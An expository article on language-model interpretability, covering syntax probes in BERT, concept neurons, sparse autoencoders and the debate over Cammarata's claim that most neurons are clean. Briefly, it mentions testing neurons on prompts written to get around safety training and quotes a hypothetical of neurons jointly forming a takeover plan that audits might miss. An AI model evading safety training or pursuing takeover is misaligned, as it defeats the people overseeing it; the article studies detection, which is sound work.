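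The tree also seems to form gradually. *Derivational Probing* (2025) follows parts of the tree through BERT's layers, and Vigneaux and colleagues cite it as evidence that BERT builds small groups of words before larger structures. They also found that deeper layers were better at recovering links between distant words, which is consistent with this order.

### Whether the model uses the structure

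*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that a model uses to make a prediction, a distinction that ablation also made necessary for image units. One way to test whether a language model uses a kind of information is concept erasure, which removes that information from the vectors and compares the model's predictions before and after. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies this method to syntactic features.

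*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which removing the information a probe had found changed a model's behaviour predictably, but not consistently across models or probes. The paper itself compares probe results with model behaviour on minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For most models, in about 40% to 60% of cases, either the probe identified the crucial link between words and the model failed the pair, or the probe missed the link and the model passed.

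That figure looks no better than chance, but it depends heavily on how accurate the model and the probe each are. If a model passes 90% of the pairs and a probe finds the crucial link in 50%, the two must disagree in 40% to 60% of cases, however closely they are related. Such a result shows that the probe is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the model makes no use of grammar.

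Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on heads that connect verbs to their subjects and, as a control, on randomly chosen heads. The specialized heads had a significantly stronger effect on grammatical predictions, but on only one of two measures. This is some causal evidence that such heads influence predictions, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the ski-resort experiment on image units.

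### Parsing compared with segmentation

Syntax trees in BERT, like segmentation masks in DINO, are not part of the training signal, and researchers find them by comparing the trained network with human annotations. In both cases, the trained network matches the annotations much better than an untrained one.

A language model receives text already cut into tokens, most of which are whole words, whereas image patches often straddle the border between two parts. In the sentences that Clark and colleagues used, only about 8% of words were split into several tokens, and the researchers combined the attention weights of the pieces. Finding structure in text therefore mostly means deciding which tokens belong together, which is closer to matching a horse's head with its legs than to tracing an outline.

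Phrases also have no equivalent of the change in brightness that often marks an object's edge. Punctuation marks some phrase boundaries, but annotators otherwise follow a theory of grammar, and theories disagree about points such as which word heads a prepositional phrase. Hewitt and Manning say their probe depends less on such choices because it predicts distances. In possessives, one of BERT's attention heads picks out the "'s" instead of the word the annotators chose, and Clark and colleagues counted this as correct. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains probes on a standard set of dependency trees and uses them to look for distinctions from a different theory.

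Finally, a tree can group the words of a sentence correctly and still get its meaning wrong. The mistaken tree for "Dogs near cats bark loudly" makes "cats" the subject of "bark", but it still keeps "dogs near cats" together as one phrase attached to the verb. A score based only on that grouping, like the IoU of a mask, would be perfect.

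## Concept neurons in language models

A transformer language model has the same kind of layers as a vision transformer. Its neurons are the hidden units of the small network that follows each attention step, and each neuron outputs one number per token. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic. This neuron looks like a counterpart of the lamp units in the scene classifier. Estimates of the share of neurons that are this easy to name have ranged from under 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026.

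### The counts of 2023

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. The total of 307,200 neurons was too many for people to examine, so GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text with one neuron's activation on each token, and it described in a few words what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The researchers scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real values.

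One such score is the share of the variance that the guesses explain:

R² = 1 − Σₜ (aₜ − sₜ)² / Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²

Here *aₜ* is the real activation on token *t*, *sₜ* is the guess, and *ā* is the average activation. Perfect guesses score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons. That is 1.7% of all the neurons, the same share that Cammarata now says were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

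A low score may mean that the neuron has no describable meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-4 predicted its activations badly from a good description. Human-written descriptions also scored poorly, so bad descriptions by GPT-4 cannot be the only cause.

Anthropic researchers got an even worse result in the same year from a small one-layer model. A person rated neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

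Other studies found a mixture of clean and unclear neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that could use only a few neurons at a time:

P(feature) = σ( b + Σₖ∈S wₖ aₖ ), with at most *K* neurons in the set *S*

If a probe that reads one neuron (*K* = 1) detects French text almost as well as a probe that reads many, that neuron carries most of the information. If accuracy keeps rising as *K* grows, the information is spread across several neurons. The probing study found a single neuron for French, and also word pairs that the model represented with many overlapping neurons. An earlier study by Geva and colleagues looked for patterns in the passages that activated each neuron of a small language model, and found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

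### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

Shone and Dunlap trace the move away from neurons to three observations. Neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and automatic explanations of them often fit badly or change with the collection of text. A model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

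Superposition could explain why a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Sparse autoencoders were proposed as a remedy because they search for directions that may not be visible in single neurons. This seemed to work in Anthropic's one-layer model, where the median sparse autoencoder feature scored 12 on the scale that gave the median neuron 0.

The autoencoder's features, however, come from a second network that only approximates the first, so an experimenter who studies them may miss something that the original computes. Newer evidence also suggests that they have less of an advantage over neurons than researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used this to trace circuits directly between neurons.

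An article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), reports Cammarata's finding that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. If this holds generally, autoencoders would sometimes blur what they are meant to separate. But how broadly a feature responds also depends on the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, so one comparison can't establish whether the finding holds for all autoencoders.

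### Poles and jobs in Qwen3-32B

The language half of Cammarata's essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" do one main job, often with minor extensions. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many recent language models compute each activation as a product of two numbers:

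a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *x* is the token's vector, and *g* and *u* are learned weights. The first factor acts as a gate that is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative and nearly equal to g · x when g · x is strongly positive. If g · x is 3, the gate is about 2.9, so the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The layer then adds *a* times the neuron's output vector *w* to the token's vector, so positive and negative activations move the token's vector in opposite directions.

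Describing the poles separately makes sense because they have opposite effects, but it changes the count. A neuron that responds to French at one pole and to dates at the other would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron has two jobs. If the two poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that 81% of neurons had one main job at each pole. GPT-2 XL uses a different activation function, which never falls below about −0.17, so its neurons have only one pole with large activations.

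Cammarata also used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% had just one main meaning. Sampling error could shift that figure by only about four percentage points either way, and the model is the same, so the increase from 1.7% must come from the tools and the standard used.

| Year | Model | Counted | Standard | Share that passed |
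|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job | Roughly 90% |

The choice of standard can change whether a neuron counts as responding to one concept. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on 10 of 1,000 tokens, all about the Titanic, 1 on 400 other tokens with nothing obvious in common, and 0 on the rest. Someone who looks only at the strong activations would say that it does. But a description that predicts those ten activations perfectly and gives the average for all other tokens explains only 47% of the variance, so the neuron fails the 2023 test.

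Mowshowitz therefore denies that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is like for like. Cammarata makes some of the same points in a footnote. The share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he looked more closely at smaller sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have left out the overall score, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

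Some neurons that first seemed to respond to unrelated inputs were responding to something those inputs share, which other people can check. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses containing Base64, a code that writes data as ordinary characters. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". Matching letters alone would not explain this, because Base64 turns "pro" into "cHJv" but a space followed by "pr" into "IHBy". Anyone could test the neuron on encoded words without "pr", which should not activate it.

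The chain from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is harder to judge. Cammarata calls it recursive generalization, the same outward growth he proposes for image units. "Do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so a person who knew only the original meaning would not have predicted it.

### Using descriptions to predict and replace activations

In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues test descriptions more strictly in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents, language models that can run experiments, wrote the descriptions. A judge model then used each description to guess the neuron's activations token by token, and the researchers ran Qwen with these guesses in place of the real values. In the range of high activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. For example, if switching it off raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible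 replacement lowered it by 0.008, a score of 73% would mean that the guesses lowered it by about 0.006.

This test is better than asking whether a description sounds right, because a vague description would produce poor guesses and repair little. The test still covers only part of each neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, where they found that neurons have most of their effect. Network Dissection kept even less, only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations.

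The agents also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. If a description leads to such a passage, it is at least partly right about what the neuron responds to. But very strong activations reveal little about weaker ones, which was also the problem with synthesized images in vision.

Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations for each token to show that the weak ones matter little. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

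*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when all were allowed the same rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean examining more neurons in a larger model, even if each one was easier to name.

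The router may also make expert neurons look cleaner than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that these neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The post defers this check on Goodfire's model, where the same may not happen because the router depends much less on which word the token is. The post also measures only how many neurons a model needs, and a labelling study is planned to test the 90% figure.

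The choice of text could change the results too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests adding gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and prompts written to get around the model's safety training. The request is reasonable because a neuron that seems to respond to one concept on ordinary web pages could have a second function that appears only in unusual text. That second function would matter most to people who want to use neurons to catch dangerous behaviour.

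### One output for different inputs

Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that adds "John" when the prompt is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the passages that activate this neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automatic description of those activations did not mention John.

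A neuron adds the same output vector *w* every time, apart from its size and sign. If a neuron served two unrelated concepts, *w* would have to contain both, and the neuron would tend to add both whenever it was strongly active. Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against arbitrary mixing, and it does not require finding a common theme in the inputs. However, their tool for reading output vectors could miss a second concept that is hard to express as words.

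Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. So two of the three reasons for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis now look weaker, and the third looks like less of an obstacle.

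### How other researchers reacted

The most enthusiastic responses came from people at OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science, and Dean Ball called the day it was published possibly one of the most important in deep learning. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more careful and acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about his neurons and wrong about what follows from them. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that the excitement came largely from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists were calling the work "fine".

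Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also worries that the explanations may be incomplete, because a neuron that is partly understood could still have another role in combination with others. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

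According to inneratom-ai, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs about 187,000 neurons for each token. If 2% to 4% of these were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of the larger model, about 3,700 to 7,500 neurons would be unexplained at every token. Many of them may do nothing important, but an auditor would not know which.

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) repeats two harsher criticisms of the essay, both from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and that the hard problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

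Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because naming neurons doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now that the companion paper has replaced part of the hunch with measurements, but those measurements don't resolve his doubt about the harder problems.

Cammarata has conceded that some people took his claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The companion paper addresses this last point by tracing which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output. Tigges and colleagues group these connections into "modes", or kinds of job the neuron does. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

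高 reports that Cammarata also claimed, in his replies on X, that better models are easier to interpret. The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B is consistent with this, but the two percentages measure different things. In vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite trend using their automatic measure of interpretability.

### Random networks can score well too

Even a feature description that scores well may not be evidence that the model learned anything. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on untrained copies with random weights. They used a language model to describe the features and scored the descriptions automatically. The average scores differed little between the trained and random models.

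A transformer with random weights still assigns a different vector to each word in its vocabulary, and its layers preserve some of those differences. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday". This feature is very easy to describe, and the description predicts its activations almost perfectly, but the feature reflects only which word is present. A feature for sarcasm would be much better evidence of learning, but it would probably score lower because sarcasm is harder to recognize.

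The experiment used features from sparse autoencoders, so it does not show that Qwen3-32B with random weights would also have 90% clean poles. A neuron in a random network is a random combination of its inputs and might respond to a set of words that nobody could summarize. Running Cammarata's audit on such a network would show how many of its poles are clean. If 30% were, training would account for 60 of the 90 percentage points, but if 85% were, it would account for only 5.

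Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, which tests whether neurons are special among all the directions in a trained layer, much like the rotation experiment with AlexNet. This baseline does not show what training contributed. The software entrepreneur Mike Knoop asked on X whether "cleanliness" could become a standard measure for networks, and Cammarata thought this would not be hard. Such a measure would need baselines for both questions before anyone could use it to compare models.

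### Spiders, eyes and drawings made of text

A few units connect images and language directly. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found that some neurons in CLIP's image network respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and pictures of the written word "spider". The essay's idea of recursive generalization also comes from this study.

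CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions. A photograph of a spider and a photograph of a sign that reads "spider" may both have captions containing that word, so a neuron that responds to both is useful. This also leads to mistakes. When researchers put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

These neurons are in a network that receives pixels, so researchers can place the word beside an unrelated object and use a mask for each to check whether the activation map covers the writing. A text-only model receives no image, but it can process a drawing made of typed characters, or SVG, a code that describes an image as a list of shapes with coordinates. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a language model had features for eyes, mouths and other parts in both formats. The same feature for eyes could respond to the characters that formed the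 eyes of a typed face, to SVG code that drew eyes, and to the word "eyes" in ordinary prose.

A circle in SVG is only a position and a radius, so it could as easily be a wheel or a button as an eye. The surrounding shapes have to establish that it is an eye, which makes this a clearer case of a semantic part than a feature that repeats the word "eye". The researchers also turned a frown into a smile by changing the strength of some features while the model was drawing, which shows that the features affect what it draws. However, the features came from a learned dictionary, so the result does not show that a single neuron detects eyes.

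### When readers supply both the name and the test

Annotators outlined lamps for Broden without seeing the units that would later be tested on them, so nobody could adjust a mask to make a particular unit look better. The outlines could still contain mistakes, and the list of concepts reflected human choices. Most descriptions of language neurons lack this check. For example, one neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No collection of text has labels for that feeling, so readers have to invent the description and decide which passages fit it. When language models do both jobs, they may miss the same things.

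Some concepts in text can be labeled independently of the neuron being studied. Decoding a Base64-encoded address shows whether it contains "pr", and treebanks provide grammatical labels that linguists made for other purposes. SVG may offer the closest match to a segmentation mask, because a computer can draw the code as a picture and record which pixels each shape covers. A person could outline the eyes in that picture without seeing the code or the model's activations, and the researcher could then compare the outline with the activations. The code would have to contain no comments or names that mention eyes, because the model could use those words to identify them.

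For other neurons, one reader could write the description and another could mark every token that fits it in fresh text, without seeing the activations. If the neuron was strongly active on 20 tokens and the second reader marked 50, with 15 in common, the IoU would be 15/55, or 0.27. Having several readers mark the same passages would also show how much of the disagreement comes from the neuron and how much from the description. A low score for the neuron means little if the readers can't agree on which tokens fit the description.
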